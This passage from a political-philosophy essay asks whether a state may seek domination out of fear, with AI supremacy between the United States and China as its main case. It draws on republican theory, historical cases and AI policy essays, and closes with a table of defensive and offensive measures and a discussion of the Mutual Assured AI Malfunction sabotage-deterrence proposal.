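Republican theorists hold that having power over others can be wrong even if the holder never uses it badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives their standard examples. A well-meaning master might leave his slaves alone nearly all the time, but they would still be slaves. An imperial power might neglect its colony so thoroughly that the colonists hardly notice it, but it could change its policy at any time. In 1769 Joseph Priestley said of the lightly governed American colonies that if the people of England could make the colonists pay one penny, they could make them pay their last one. On this view, freedom requires someone to reduce the master's power, however kindly the master uses it.

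Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, extends this to relations between states. One party dominates another in some choice if it can deliberately interfere in that choice without the other's permission or control, whether by removing an option, penalising it or lying about it. Even a benevolent colonial government that protected its subjects well from each other would dominate them all, because only its own goodwill would keep it serving them.

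Pettit thinks it is bad for one state to dominate another because of what this does to the dominated state's citizens. It isn't bad in itself, since a state is a corporate body, like a company. Citizens can't control a government that has to do what an outsider wants, so the outsider's power over their government is power over them. His rough test is whether the representatives of different countries can speak frankly to each other, with none forced into the "mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant" and none entitled to talk like a master.

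Pettit derives from this a limit on what any state can claim for itself. A person can claim freedom only in choices that everyone in the society could enjoy at the same time, which rules out a freedom to push others around. Similarly, a people can expect to escape domination only in choices where all peoples could escape it, and these don't include interfering with other peoples, except perhaps in retaliation for an earlier offence. So no state has a claim to a kind of safety that only one state can have. This goes further than the symmetry objection, because it bars both rivals from seeking mastery, which Hobbes's state of nature allows them to do.

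If this theory means that a state is free only when nobody *could* interfere with it, then no ordinary state is free, because the rest of the world could always unite against it. Only a state that dominated all the others would be free, and republicanism would support premise 3.

Pettit answers that only agents can dominate, and a coalition that nobody has formed isn't an agent. This isn't very reassuring to a state whose neighbours could form one next month. His better answer is that people need enough protection to have no reason for fear or deference, by reasonable local standards, and many states could reach that threshold together.

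Other critics, from William Paley in 1785 to several recent philosophers, have argued that what republicans call freedom from domination is just security against interference. If so, a hegemon that was certain to stay kind would leave everybody's freedom intact. But nobody can be certain how a government will behave decades from now, so this view weakens the objection to defensive domination without removing it.

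Niko Kolodny, though sympathetic to the republicans, challenges them differently, arguing that we really object to subordination, or being somebody's inferior, rather than domination. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, answers him by defending the older Roman idea that a slave lacked freedom however much latitude the master allowed. The outcome of this dispute hardly matters here, because a people that lives at another's mercy is both dominated and subordinate.

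Dominating a rival is no easier to justify when its people already live under a dictator, because a foreign master can still take freedom from them. Pettit's account leaves room for something like the opposite view, since he gives a claim against outside domination only to states that represent their people. In *The Domination of States* (2016), the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke argues against him that dominating even an unrepresentative state means dominating its people, because it takes away their power to constitute a state of their own. She concludes that nobody can justify such domination as a way of making individuals freer.

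The republicans' practical advice is less satisfying. According to *Free states for free citizens!?*, theorists such as Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni want international institutions that would guarantee non-domination among states, while states remain the main place where citizens govern themselves. Pettit adds that states could defend their rights alone or with others in a similar position. These proposals resemble Hobbes's remedy, but with weaker enforcement or none. They give a frightened government something to build over several decades, but little help in the meantime.

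### Jefferson's wolf

Slaveholders in the American South were already dominant, and some of them used the argument from fear to explain why they couldn't stop. In *Thomas Jefferson to John Holmes*, a letter of 22 April 1820, the former president discusses the quarrel over whether to admit Missouri as a slave state. He says that slaves are "misnamed" property, and that he would give his up without a second thought if the country could free all slaves and send them abroad. But as things stood, he wrote, "we have the wolf by the ear", and could neither hold him nor safely let him go. He saw justice in one scale and self-preservation in the other. He used the wolf image again in an 1824 letter to the poet Lydia Huntley Sigourney, which is listed on Monticello's *Wolf by the ear (Quotation)* page.

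The fear had some basis. In 1804, after a long war in which France had tried to restore slavery, Haiti's new government had most of the remaining French inhabitants killed.

But Jefferson and his fellow slaveholders had created the danger they feared, or inherited it from people who had. A kidnapper has no right to keep his prisoner in the cellar just because she might come back with a gun if he released her. On Rusten's reading, Athens was in the same position, since it feared the allies it already ruled. The people Hobbes describes at least fear equals they haven't yet harmed.

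Some of the people at risk were innocent, including the slaveholders' children and the many white Southerners who owned no slaves. The danger to them was a reason to free the slaves carefully. It might have justified spending a great deal of the slaveholders' money on land for the freed people and on keeping the peace. It couldn't justify continuing slavery, because enslaved children were just as innocent.

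In the same letter, Jefferson opposes limits on taking slaves into new territory. He says that spreading them over a larger area would make them individually happier and bring emancipation closer, because more people would share the burden. He was arguing for slavery to spread while claiming to be trapped in it, which should make us suspicious of his whole argument. The number of slaves in the United States grew from about 1.5 million in 1820 to nearly 4 million in 1860. Jefferson enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime and freed only a handful.

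When the Civil War ended slavery in 1865, the freed people didn't take the mass revenge that many slaveholders had predicted. Most of the organised violence in the following decades was against them. The Union army occupied the South in the first years, so this doesn't settle whether emancipation would have been safe in 1820. But it is evidence that Jefferson had misjudged which side had more to fear from the other.

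### Survival without justice

Afrikaners, the descendants of mostly Dutch settlers in South Africa, had a better claim to know what domination was like. Britain had conquered their republics in a brutal war at the start of the twentieth century, and they were a minority in a mostly black country. Discussing their later arguments in *Survival in Justice* (1994), Hermann Giliomee says nationalist politicians tend to argue that past oppression, or the disaster that would follow a loss of self-determination, makes loyalty to the group matter more than anything else. Usually only exceptional individuals, often poets or novelists, insist on reconciling survival with universal moral demands.

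In essays from around 1950, the poet N. P. van Wyk Louw asked what moral right a small nation had to wish to survive as a nation. He answered that it needed a culture worth defending and had to live justly with its neighbours. He imagined a people that had done everything possible to defend itself and then faced a last temptation, "to believe that bare survival is preferable to survival in justice". He thought the right response was "I would rather perish than survive through injustice". Moodie (2009) translates and discusses the essays in *N.P. van Wyk Louw and the Moral Predicament of Afrikaner Nationalism*.

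This is a very direct rejection of premise 4. One objection is that a poet can choose to perish, but a government can't make that choice for everyone else. Louw partly answered this by asking how long a small people could survive if the best people inside and outside it found it hateful. On that view, injustice also makes a people less likely to survive.

Louw's principle had much less effect in practice than it had seemed likely to have. He argued in 1946 that South Africa could grant everyone equal individual rights only "over the dead body" of the Afrikaner people. He therefore proposed the separate development of the country's groups, which he hoped would be just to all of them. Moodie thinks this argument, or something very like it, was the moral basis for the policy of separate African homelands under Hendrik Verwoerd, the prime minister most closely associated with apartheid. Both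 supporters and critics of apartheid quoted Louw's phrase about survival with justice. The literary scholar Mark Sanders calls him an apologist for apartheid, and the South African Institute of Race Relations (IRR) has published a discussion of how widely readings of him differ. Moodie finds hardly a trace of racism in Louw's writings and thinks Sanders's judgment is too easy.

Whichever of them is right, Louw went wrong by assuming that his people could not survive equal rights in one state. He refused to secure their survival through injustice, so he looked for a just form of separation. Moodie observes that the debate took place among Afrikaners, with almost no black South Africans taking part. This left out the people who could have told them that the assumption was wrong. Louw himself had written that a dominant group never gets the correction its judgment needs.

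Meanwhile, measures adopted out of fear continued after the fear had faded. After 1948 the governing National Party tried to take the vote from "coloured" people, mostly Afrikaans speakers of mixed ancestry, because it feared they would cost it its narrow majority. The courts blocked the first attempt. By then the party's supporters in the Cape, where these voters lived, could see that the coloured vote was no threat, but the government enlarged the Senate to get the votes it needed and disenfranchised them anyway. In 1960 some Cape nationalists proposed a small reform that would let coloured people, who shared the Afrikaners' language and church, elect their own representatives to Parliament. Verwoerd refused, saying that concessions would only lead to more demands and that "The survival of a People is at stake".

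Some Afrikaners later turned this argument against apartheid. According to *Critical Afrikaner Intellectuals and Apartheid, 1943–1958*, André du Toit drew on Louw in 1983 to argue for abandoning apartheid as a way to secure Afrikaner survival. In 1994, South Africans of all races voted together. Afrikaners lost control of the state, but they kept their votes, their language and most of their property, under a constitution with an independent judiciary and entrenched rights, which were among the safeguards Louw had wanted in a democracy. This was the third outcome he had ruled out in 1946. It took years of negotiation, and things might have gone much worse under other leaders, so the case doesn't prove that giving up domination is always safe. But it does show that thoughtful people in a dominant group wrongly believed they would lose everything if they stopped dominating others.

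### When there is no third outcome

Suppose a government isn't making this mistake. Either state A will dominate state B or B will dominate A, and A's government knows it.

Hobbes would say that A may dominate B if it can, and that B may do the same to A. The liberty is most plausible in this case, because Hobbes withdraws it only where there is some hope of peace, and here there is none. But it gives B no duty to submit and outsiders no reason to take A's side.

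Perhaps A would have an excuse instead. The traditional example is a shipwrecked sailor who pushes another off a plank that can hold only one of them. In *The Science of Right*, Kant concludes that the act is wrong but that no court could usefully punish it, because the threat of a later execution can't outweigh the fear of drowning now. This seems about right for a state too, if it really has no alternative and little time to think. We wouldn't be in much of a position to condemn it, but an excuse wouldn't make the domination acceptable to B.

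To justify dominating B, A would need reasons that an impartial person could accept. Such a person would consider how many people would live under each ruler, how badly they would live, for how long, and how much killing it would take to decide who rules. These considerations might favour A, but they might equally favour B, and then A would have to accept subjection or admit that it was favouring its own people. Most of us think that people may give extra weight to their own lives and families, so whether A is justified would depend on how much extra weight it needs.

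If the subjection of either A's people or B's people counts as one unit of harm, and a bid by A is certain to succeed, then bidding causes one unit of harm, to B. Holding back leads to one unit of harm, to A, only if A really had to dominate B or be dominated. If A thinks the chance of that is *f*, the expected harm of holding back is *f*, so an impartial person would want A to hold back whenever *f* is below 100%. If A counts its own people's subjection *k* times as heavily, the expected harm of holding back becomes *fk*, and A will prefer to bid when *k* is greater than 1/*f*.

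When the choice is certainly forced, any preference A has for its own people is enough to favor seeking domination. At *f* = 50%, A has to count its own people's subjection more than twice as heavily as B's, and at 10% more than ten times. If the winner would also dominate harmless countries with four times B's population, the weight A needs at *f* = 50% rises from two to six. A would then have to treat the subjection of one of its own citizens as worse than that of six foreigners, most of whom had never threatened it.

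The permission to favour one's own side can decide a truly forced choice, but it soon stops applying when there is doubt about whether the choice is forced, and there nearly always is. Jefferson and Louw were intelligent and had thought about their situations for years, yet both were too sure that there were only two possibilities.

People on neither side matter even more when the rivals are competing for a decisive strategic advantage. Nearly four-fifths of humanity lives outside the United States and China. If one of those two countries were certain to dominate the world, most of the people affected would have no reason to care which was more afraid of the other. They would want to know how each country would treat them and whether they could ever end its rule.

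Even if A was truly forced to choose between dominating B and being dominated, it may no longer face that choice once it has won. B can't dominate it for the time being, and A has the power to create a third outcome in which neither dominates the other. It could disarm B and leave B's people to govern themselves, or share power with other states in an authority that all of them can check. Hobbes's rule that people should give up their right to all things when others will do so too would then apply to the winner, who has the least to lose by going first. A reason for seizing power over a rival is therefore not by itself a reason for keeping it. The United States occupied Japan in 1945, rewrote its constitution, and handed the government back in 1952, though it kept its bases there.

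## Does it matter whether the dominant state would be a democracy?

Two rivals who fear each other may have the same excuse for seeking domination, but one might rule worse than the other. If one is a democracy and the other a dictatorship, people in third countries have a reason to care which wins, and the democracy may be able to justify a bid for domination that fear alone couldn't justify. Many people who want the United States to reach superintelligence before China reason this way.

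### The case for a democratic lead

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, is an early statement of the argument. Aschenbrenner observes that no past dictatorship was permanent, since soldiers could always turn on the ruler and people could revolt. A dictator with robot police, mass surveillance and nearly perfect lie detection would escape those dangers, and with a decisive lead over other countries might impose his rule on them too. Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, but he doesn't want to find out, given the million Uyghurs it put in camps and its crushing of Hong Kong.

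He says he favours democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants a system that can notice and correct its mistakes, so his argument doesn't depend on American values being better. This is a better argument than national pride. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, a forum post by a non-American who supports an American lead, reaches a similar conclusion. The writer guesses that average welfare under a dominant Communist Party might be fairly high, and that repression might loosen once nobody could threaten the party. The main loss would be the moral progress that comes from people being free to argue for strange new ideas.

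Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of advanced chips, keep adversaries from getting them, and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until its remaining opponents gave up competing. Amadori and colleagues quote his hope that the democracies could turn their lead into a "durable advantage" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* describes the result more bluntly as the "long-term hegemony of Western democracies".

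Amodei has since become warier of the democracies themselves. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he ranked the actors he most feared would use AI to seize power, putting the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of AI companies like his own. He still wants to arm democracies because he sees no other way to stop autocracies, but he compares them to an immune system that can turn on the body. He would let them use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

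Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, but rejects the picture of a race with a finish line. In June Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, described a coalition of sovereign states that would share chips, defend each other and reject AI-powered repression. It would begin with democracies and admit any country that met its standards, while making it less and less attractive to stay outside. By September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also wanted democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments on the pace of AI development. (Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it would profit from the export controls he recommends. That is a reason to check his argument, though it isn't an objection to it.)

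A two-year lead is much less than world domination. But in the January essay Amodei also says that a coalition with "predominance in powerful AI" could contain autocracies and limit what they do to their own people. To do that, it would need power that the autocracies couldn't check.

The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, makes a simpler claim, which does not depend on the United States being a democracy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote its statement that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". In his message at the front, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

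### What the argument needs besides fear

Any state, including China, has an interest in not losing, however it chooses its leaders. The claim about democracy therefore belongs to the moral case for racing, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate from the self-interested one. One might believe that a liberal democracy's victory would be much better for the world because it is less likely to abuse a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a dominant democracy might mostly leave other states alone, or might spread liberal democracy and entrench it. These outcomes would be very different for foreigners, because a state that entrenches a form of government in other countries is ruling them, however good that form of government is.

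How much better the democracy has to be depends on what would happen without its bid. In the earlier example of a bid's effect on harmless states, the bidder had a 60% chance of dominating everyone and cut its rival's chance from 30% to 10%. Suppose the bidder is a democracy and the rival a dictatorship, and that domination by the dictatorship does one unit of harm and domination by the democracy does *d* units. The expected harm is 0.3 units if the democracy holds back and 0.6*d* + 0.1 if it bids, so the bid is better only if *d* is below one third.

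Many people would put *d* well below a third, which may be right for the first few years, but *d* could rise later. Suppose it is 0.2 while the democracy lasts and 1 if the democracy decays into a dictatorship with the same powers. The bid then stops being worthwhile once the chance of decay is above one in six. If the chance of decay is 1% each year, the cumulative chance passes one in six in the nineteenth year and reaches 63% after a century. This calculation leaves out the danger that the race starts a war or produces an AI that nobody controls.

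But if the dictatorship is certain to dominate everyone unless the democracy does, the bid is better whenever *d* is below 1. So the democratic version still relies heavily on Alcibiades' claim that one must rule or be ruled.

### Leading states that tie their own hands

The political scientist John Ikenberry gives the best reason to expect that a dominant democracy would behave well. In *After Victory* (2001), he compares what the winners of great wars did in 1815, 1919 and 1945. A winner can dominate other states, withdraw, or join institutions that limit how it uses its power. Ikenberry argues that joining is often in its interest, because weaker states that fear it less will cooperate without constant coercion, and rules it makes while strong may still serve it after it declines. He thinks democracies are better at binding themselves because they debate policy in public, foreign governments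 can lobby them, and they can't easily abandon a treaty quietly.

Just after 1945, the United States had by far the world's largest economy and the only atomic bombs, yet western European governments mostly asked it for more involvement. When the Soviet Union collapsed, some leading realists expected NATO to fall apart, but its members stayed and other countries sought to join. A leading state that doesn't frighten its allies may therefore avoid provoking the kind of coalition that defeated Napoleon and Hitler.

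A decisive strategic advantage removes both of the leading state's reasons for binding itself. That state doesn't need weaker states to cooperate if it can easily compel them, and it has no reason to prepare for decline if nobody can ever catch up. The Soviet Union also contributed to American restraint after 1945 by giving Washington a reason to keep its allies willing. So Ikenberry's argument supports a modest lead much better than an overwhelming one.

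It also suggests that a leader should bind itself early, while the others still have something to bargain with. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China a deal once it is clear that China has lost, but by then nobody could hold the United States to its side of the deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on who may build it.

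A democracy's next government can also abandon the promises of the last one. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 and has since left, rejoined and left again. It refused to accept the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling in favour of Nicaragua. In September 2025 an American official told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. A later government may think differently, but other countries can't count on that.

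### Staying a democracy

It is normal for a democracy's voters to change their minds, but more serious if they lose control of the government. The record of rich democracies is reassuring. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, which suggests a yearly risk well below 1%. There has been at least one warning since, when V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, stopped classing Hungary as a democracy in its 2020 report.

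That record comes from a world in which governments needed their people. The United States lowered its voting age to eighteen in 1971 largely because it was sending eighteen-year-olds to Vietnam. A government that gets its soldiers, its police and most of its revenue from AI has less reason to listen to anyone. The robot army that Aschenbrenner fears in a dictator's hands would obey an elected president just as well. He writes that anyone will find it difficult to resist the temptation to use such power, and hopes that Americans can rely on the wisdom of the men who wrote their constitution.

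Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic law enforcement and let the courts or a legal review panel switch them off. These proposals are sensible, but they work only if the people who command the weapons obey the courts. In *AGI, governments, and free societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) also see the opposite danger, that private groups with powerful AI might erode the state's legitimacy until it can no longer govern.

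In their 2024 article *Bounding Superpowers*, Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh apply to superintelligence the old republican worry that a republic's own army can threaten it, as foreign armies can. If a government has a weapon that no other state can resist, its own legislature and courts can't resist it either, so the weapon can undo the checks on that government's power. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also opposes racing to superintelligence, arguing that victory would give the project's controllers enough power to undermine liberal democracy.

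France came close to losing its democracy through ruling others. In May 1958, French officers fighting to keep Algeria backed an uprising against the government in Paris, took over Corsica and prepared to land troops near the capital. Parliament gave way and brought Charles de Gaulle back to power. He kept France democratic and later let Algeria go, but the Fourth Republic's constitution didn't survive. Britain is a counterexample, since it ruled about a quarter of the world's people while giving more of its own people the vote. But its officers in India had no means of overpowering the government in London, whereas an AI system that could defeat any foreign army probably could overpower the government it served.

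The competition may also concentrate power long before anyone wins. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) argues that the United States can beat China at the frontier but not at centralisation. A democracy that centralises its AI to win gives up its main strength, which is that many people can try different things. Aschenbrenner's own case for democracy rests on competition and the correction of errors, and a world with one unbeatable coalition would have less of both than a world of many independent states.

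### People without a vote

Even a democracy that stays democratic answers only to its own citizens. The best evidence of how it would act if it were dominant is how it has treated weaker peoples, especially where no rival or court could stop it.

In 1943 a famine in Bengal killed up to three million people. Bengal had an elected provincial ministry, but Britain controlled the shipping, and Churchill's war cabinet repeatedly turned down requests to send enough grain. The economist Amartya Sen has pointed out that no major famine has ever occurred in a working democracy with a free press, because governments that let voters starve lose elections. Britain was such a democracy, and its own people ate, but its elections did not protect Bengalis, who could not vote in them. Independent India, which holds its own elections, has had no famine on that scale.

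Amodei's red lines leave a similar gap. The uses of AI he rules out for democracies are *domestic* mass surveillance and propaganda, and he says there is no justification for using fully autonomous weapons against Americans. He also wants an international taboo on the worst abuses, and would call some of them crimes against humanity. But it isn't clear who would prosecute the leading members of a coalition that nobody could defeat.

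The American record in the Philippines supports both sides. The United States took the islands from Spain in 1898 and fought Filipinos who wanted independence, in a war during which as many as 200,000 civilians died. In 1934 Congress voted to leave within about ten years, and the Philippines became independent in 1946. No foreign power forced the United States to do this, though some of the votes came from farm states that wanted to keep out Philippine sugar. American democracy did correct its mistake, but about half a century after Filipinos had asked it to.

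The Cold War allows a more direct comparison between the two kinds of regime. In 1966 de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military command and told American troops to leave, and they left. Two years later Czechoslovakia's communist government relaxed censorship, and the Soviet Union invaded. This contrast is hard to explain without the difference in regimes. But in 1954 the CIA had organised the overthrow of Guatemala's elected president, so American restraint depended a good deal on who the weaker state was. Washington needed Western Europe's armies and industry, and it had no similar need for Guatemala.

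On balance, the evidence supports the view that domination by a democracy would usually be milder, but it gives much less support to the view that it would be mild for everyone. None of these cases involved a state with nothing to fear. Even a mild hegemon would be a master in the republicans' sense.

### The argument from Beijing

Chinese officials use a version of this argument with the roles reversed. China's constitution commits it to opposing "hegemonism". Deng Xiaoping, who later became China's leader, told the United Nations in 1974 that if China ever began to "play the tyrant in the world", other peoples should help the Chinese people overthrow it. In February 2023 the Chinese foreign ministry published *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, which lists American coups, wars and sanctions, and describes restrictions on chips as a form of technological hegemony.

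The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' development of AI. Amodei's coalition would do roughly that, at least at first. His September 2026 essay also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China, and Beijing called the essay a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

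The word "democracy" is not very reassuring in Beijing. In 1840, when Britain was going to war with China over the opium trade, the House of Commons rejected, by nine votes, a motion condemning the government's conduct. Communist Party leaders also have reason to fear for themselves. Aschenbrenner would promise them noninterference, but Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and he raises the possibility that autocracy is unacceptable in a world with powerful AI. A Chinese leader who read both essays could reasonably conclude that coming second in AI means losing everything.

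In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage Amodei wants. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes that struggle more likely. If so, the democratic argument may be right that democracies are better regimes and still do harm when a government acts on it.

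The Chinese version is the weaker judgment about regimes. Deng's promise never to seek hegemony didn't stop China from invading Vietnam in 1979, and in 2016 China rejected an international tribunal's ruling in favour of the Philippines, much as the United States had rejected the ruling on Nicaragua. But Americans who opposed the invasion of Iraq could say so in public and vote against the party that had started it, and in 2006 and 2008 enough of them did to defeat it, though by then a great many Iraqis had died. Chinese citizens can't vote the Communist Party out, and it censors people who accuse it of breaking Deng's promise.

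### Countries in neither camp

In 2020 Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister of Singapore, wrote that countries in the Asia-Pacific don't want to have to choose between the United States and China. Each year, Singapore's ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute asks about 2,000 officials, researchers and business people across South-East Asia which of the two their region should side with if it had to choose. Respondents narrowly favoured China in 2024 and the United States in 2025.

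In 2024, nearly four in five respondents in Vietnam, a one-party communist state, chose to align with the United States over China, while almost three in four in Indonesia, a democracy, chose China. Vietnam has fought China and still disputes islands with it, so its respondents seem to have judged each power by what it had done to their country. The survey is about alignment, which involves trade and investment as well as safety, and most respondents would presumably object to being ruled by either power. Still, if domination by a democracy were obviously better, we would expect more respondents to have chosen the United States.

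Governments outside the two camps have mostly avoided committing to either one. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one proposed by the United States and the other by China, and many countries supported both. Their most common complaint is that they have too little say over AI and too little access to it.

An American rule from January 2025 suggests how a democratic coalition might treat countries outside it. The Biden administration let eighteen allies buy advanced AI chips freely and limited sales to most other countries. Being a democracy wasn't enough to get into the favoured group, since the limits applied to India and to Poland, a NATO member. The Trump administration withdrew the rule four months later. The countries outside the favoured group had no vote on the rule or its withdrawal.

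Some smaller members of a coalition could restrain its leader, at least for now. A Dutch company makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. The United States needs both, which gives the Netherlands and Taiwan more protection than a promise would. They will lose that protection if American companies, perhaps with the help of superintelligence, learn to make the machines and the chips at home.

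## Where does self-protection end and supremacy begin?

If American companies no longer needed Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, the United States would gain power over the Netherlands and Taiwan without doing anything to either. So we can't tell from a state's intentions or weapons alone whether it is protecting itself or becoming supreme, but six questions help.

1. Does the aim have a stopping point? A state that wants to be able to repel an invasion can tell roughly when it has done enough. A state that wants to be stronger than any possible rival can't, so it will go on alarming others.
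2. Does the measure protect without threatening? Rivals have little reason to respond to a measure that can't hurt them, so it doesn't feed the security dilemma. The answer depends on how well governments can tell defence from attack.
3. Can the state undo it? The government may have misjudged its rival, and the next government may have worse motives.
4. Does it burden states that pose no threat? They have done nothing to lose their claim not to suffer harm.
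5. Has the state offered its rival a mutual alternative? If a limit on both sides would make both safe enough, going further isn't necessary. A refusal is also some evidence about the rival's aims, as long as a frightened but peaceful state could have accepted the offer.
6. Can anyone check the state that holds the lead? If nobody can, it already dominates the others.

Most of these questions are matters of degree, and a grave threat might justify a measure that is hard to undo or that burdens harmless states. The most important question is whether other states can still check the one seeking protection. If they can't, nobody can make it stop where it said it would or enforce its side of a mutual limit, and its good answers to the other questions are only promises. A reasonable line is therefore the point where other states, alone or together, lose the means to resist. That line is blurry,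 because a coalition that could resist this year might be too weak after the next breakthrough. But it allows a state to be the strongest in the world, which a ban on every kind of advantage would not.

### A ladder of measures

The table applies four theories to seven measures, starting with the most defensive. When realists approve of a measure, they judge that it would make a state safer, while just-war theorists and republicans judge that a state may do it to others. None of these schools has an agreed position on AI, so the entries extend their general principles.

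| Measure | Offensive realists | Defensive realists | Just-war theorists | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening networks and infrastructure | Yes, while looking for holes in rivals' networks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protecting a nuclear deterrent | Yes, and try to neutralise the rival's | Yes, and leave the rival's alone | Divided, because it threatens civilians | Yes, as a check on stronger states |
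| Matching a rival's AI | Yes, until a lead is possible | Yes | If the risk to everyone else is proportionate | Yes, for the same reason |
| Keeping a modest lead | Yes, and widen it | If rivals still feel secure | If the risk to everyone else is proportionate | While others could catch up or unite |
| Export controls | Yes | If they don't provoke something worse | If the harm is proportionate | If those affected have some say |
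| Sabotaging a rival's project | If it would work without a ruinous war | Rarely | As a last resort, on strong evidence | Only to stop a bid for domination |
| A permanent monopoly that disarms others | Yes, if achievable | No | No | No |

Few people object to hardening networks, but the discoveries it relies on can also be used for attack. A state that finds a flaw in widely used software can get it fixed, or keep it secret and exploit it. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Windows secret for years. Hackers stole the agency's tool for exploiting it, and in May 2017 the WannaCry attack used that tool to lock computers around the world, including many in English hospitals. Fixing a flaw also protects countries that pose no threat. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about AI safety methods. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action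 links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state has an interest in its rivals losing control of their AI, so governments have the same reason to share methods for controlling it.

A state has protected its nuclear deterrent once enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to make the attacker regret it. Waltz would consider that enough, but Mearsheimer expects great powers to seek nuclear superiority as well. A state that can destroy its rival's weapons gives that rival a reason to fire early in a crisis, and even a missile shield could have that effect. Just-war theorists worry that even a purely retaliatory arsenal usually works by threatening to kill civilians. Walzer, who wrote that nuclear weapons "explode the theory of just war", accepted deterrence only as a response to a standing emergency.

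Matching a rival's AI seems to have a clear stopping point only if each side can measure the other's systems. Suppose two states want nothing more than parity, but each overestimates the other by 10%. One builds to 1.1 times the other's level, the other responds in the same way, and after seven such increases the level has nearly doubled. Better measurement would do more to stop this than goodwill, which both sides already have. Matching also endangers third countries, because the 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues assign to a racing winner falls on everyone.

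A lead is the first step from self-protection toward supremacy that a state can't offer its rival on equal terms, because two states can't both be ahead. The best defensive reason for a lead is insurance against misjudging the rival's progress, which suggests that the lead should be only as large as the likely error. If a government can judge its rival's progress to within three months, a three-month lead covers the error, and a two-year lead needs some other justification.

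Export controls fall far short of force, and Vattel would have allowed them, since he let worried states refuse a strong power the trading privileges they gave each other. But Japan attacked the American fleet after the United States cut off its oil. Washington could lift its chip controls in a day but couldn't easily undo their effects, because they give China a reason to build an industry it might otherwise have done without. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* names "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by controlling computing power, as one of the two main sources of the controls. If winning the AI race brings less power than many American policymakers assume, the controls provide less safety while causing the same resentment. They would pass more of the tests if Washington said what China could do to have them lifted, such as accepting inspections.

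Sabotage can kill far fewer people than war. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant around 2009 and isn't known to have killed anyone. McMahan's objection to preventive war, that it kills people who aren't responsible for any threat, has little force against breaking machines. But sabotage still raises questions of necessity and evidence, and the victim of a cyberattack can't know whether an invasion will follow. Sabotage also tends to gain time without resolving the conflict. Iran replaced its centrifuges and went on enriching uranium.

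A permanent monopoly that disarms everyone else fails every test except perhaps the first, since a state that has disarmed all others cannot extend its dominance any further. Only offensive realists would recommend it, and even they think it is almost never achievable. Just-war theorists can accept disarming an aggressor for a time, but not disarming countries that have attacked nobody. Republican theorists would accept a single holder of the most dangerous systems only if all countries could check its power, in which case the monopoly would no longer belong to one state.

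### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a way to deter any state from seeking sole control of superintelligence. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state should expect its rivals to sabotage such a project, and that this will deter it from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could start with covert interference in a training run, move on to open cyberattacks on power supplies and end with missiles aimed at data centres. To keep sabotage from escalating into general war, they want governments to make clear what would provoke which response, and to build data centres away from cities.

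Rendall and colleagues quote the fear behind the proposal, which is that if several powers each accept a double-digit risk of losing control because losing to a rival seems worse, the result is "global Russian roulette". Deterrence by sabotage does fairly well on the tests because both sides can adopt it, it has a stopping point, and each side checks the other. It protects by threatening, but so does nuclear deterrence.

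A threat of sabotage deters a rival only if the rival knows where the line is and believes the threat is serious. The state making the threat also has to see when the rival crosses that line, and the sabotage has to work in time. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney criticized the idea in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed changes that he thinks the scheme needs before it can meet these conditions.

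Rapid AI self-improvement could be harder to detect than a nuclear explosion, because the data centre where it was happening might look from outside like any other busy data centre. The developer could also keep copies of a model elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's programme. Hardening networks, the most innocent measure on the ladder, would make such attacks less likely to work. If states relied on the threat of sabotage for stability, a state that made its data centres impregnable would remove its rival's protection.

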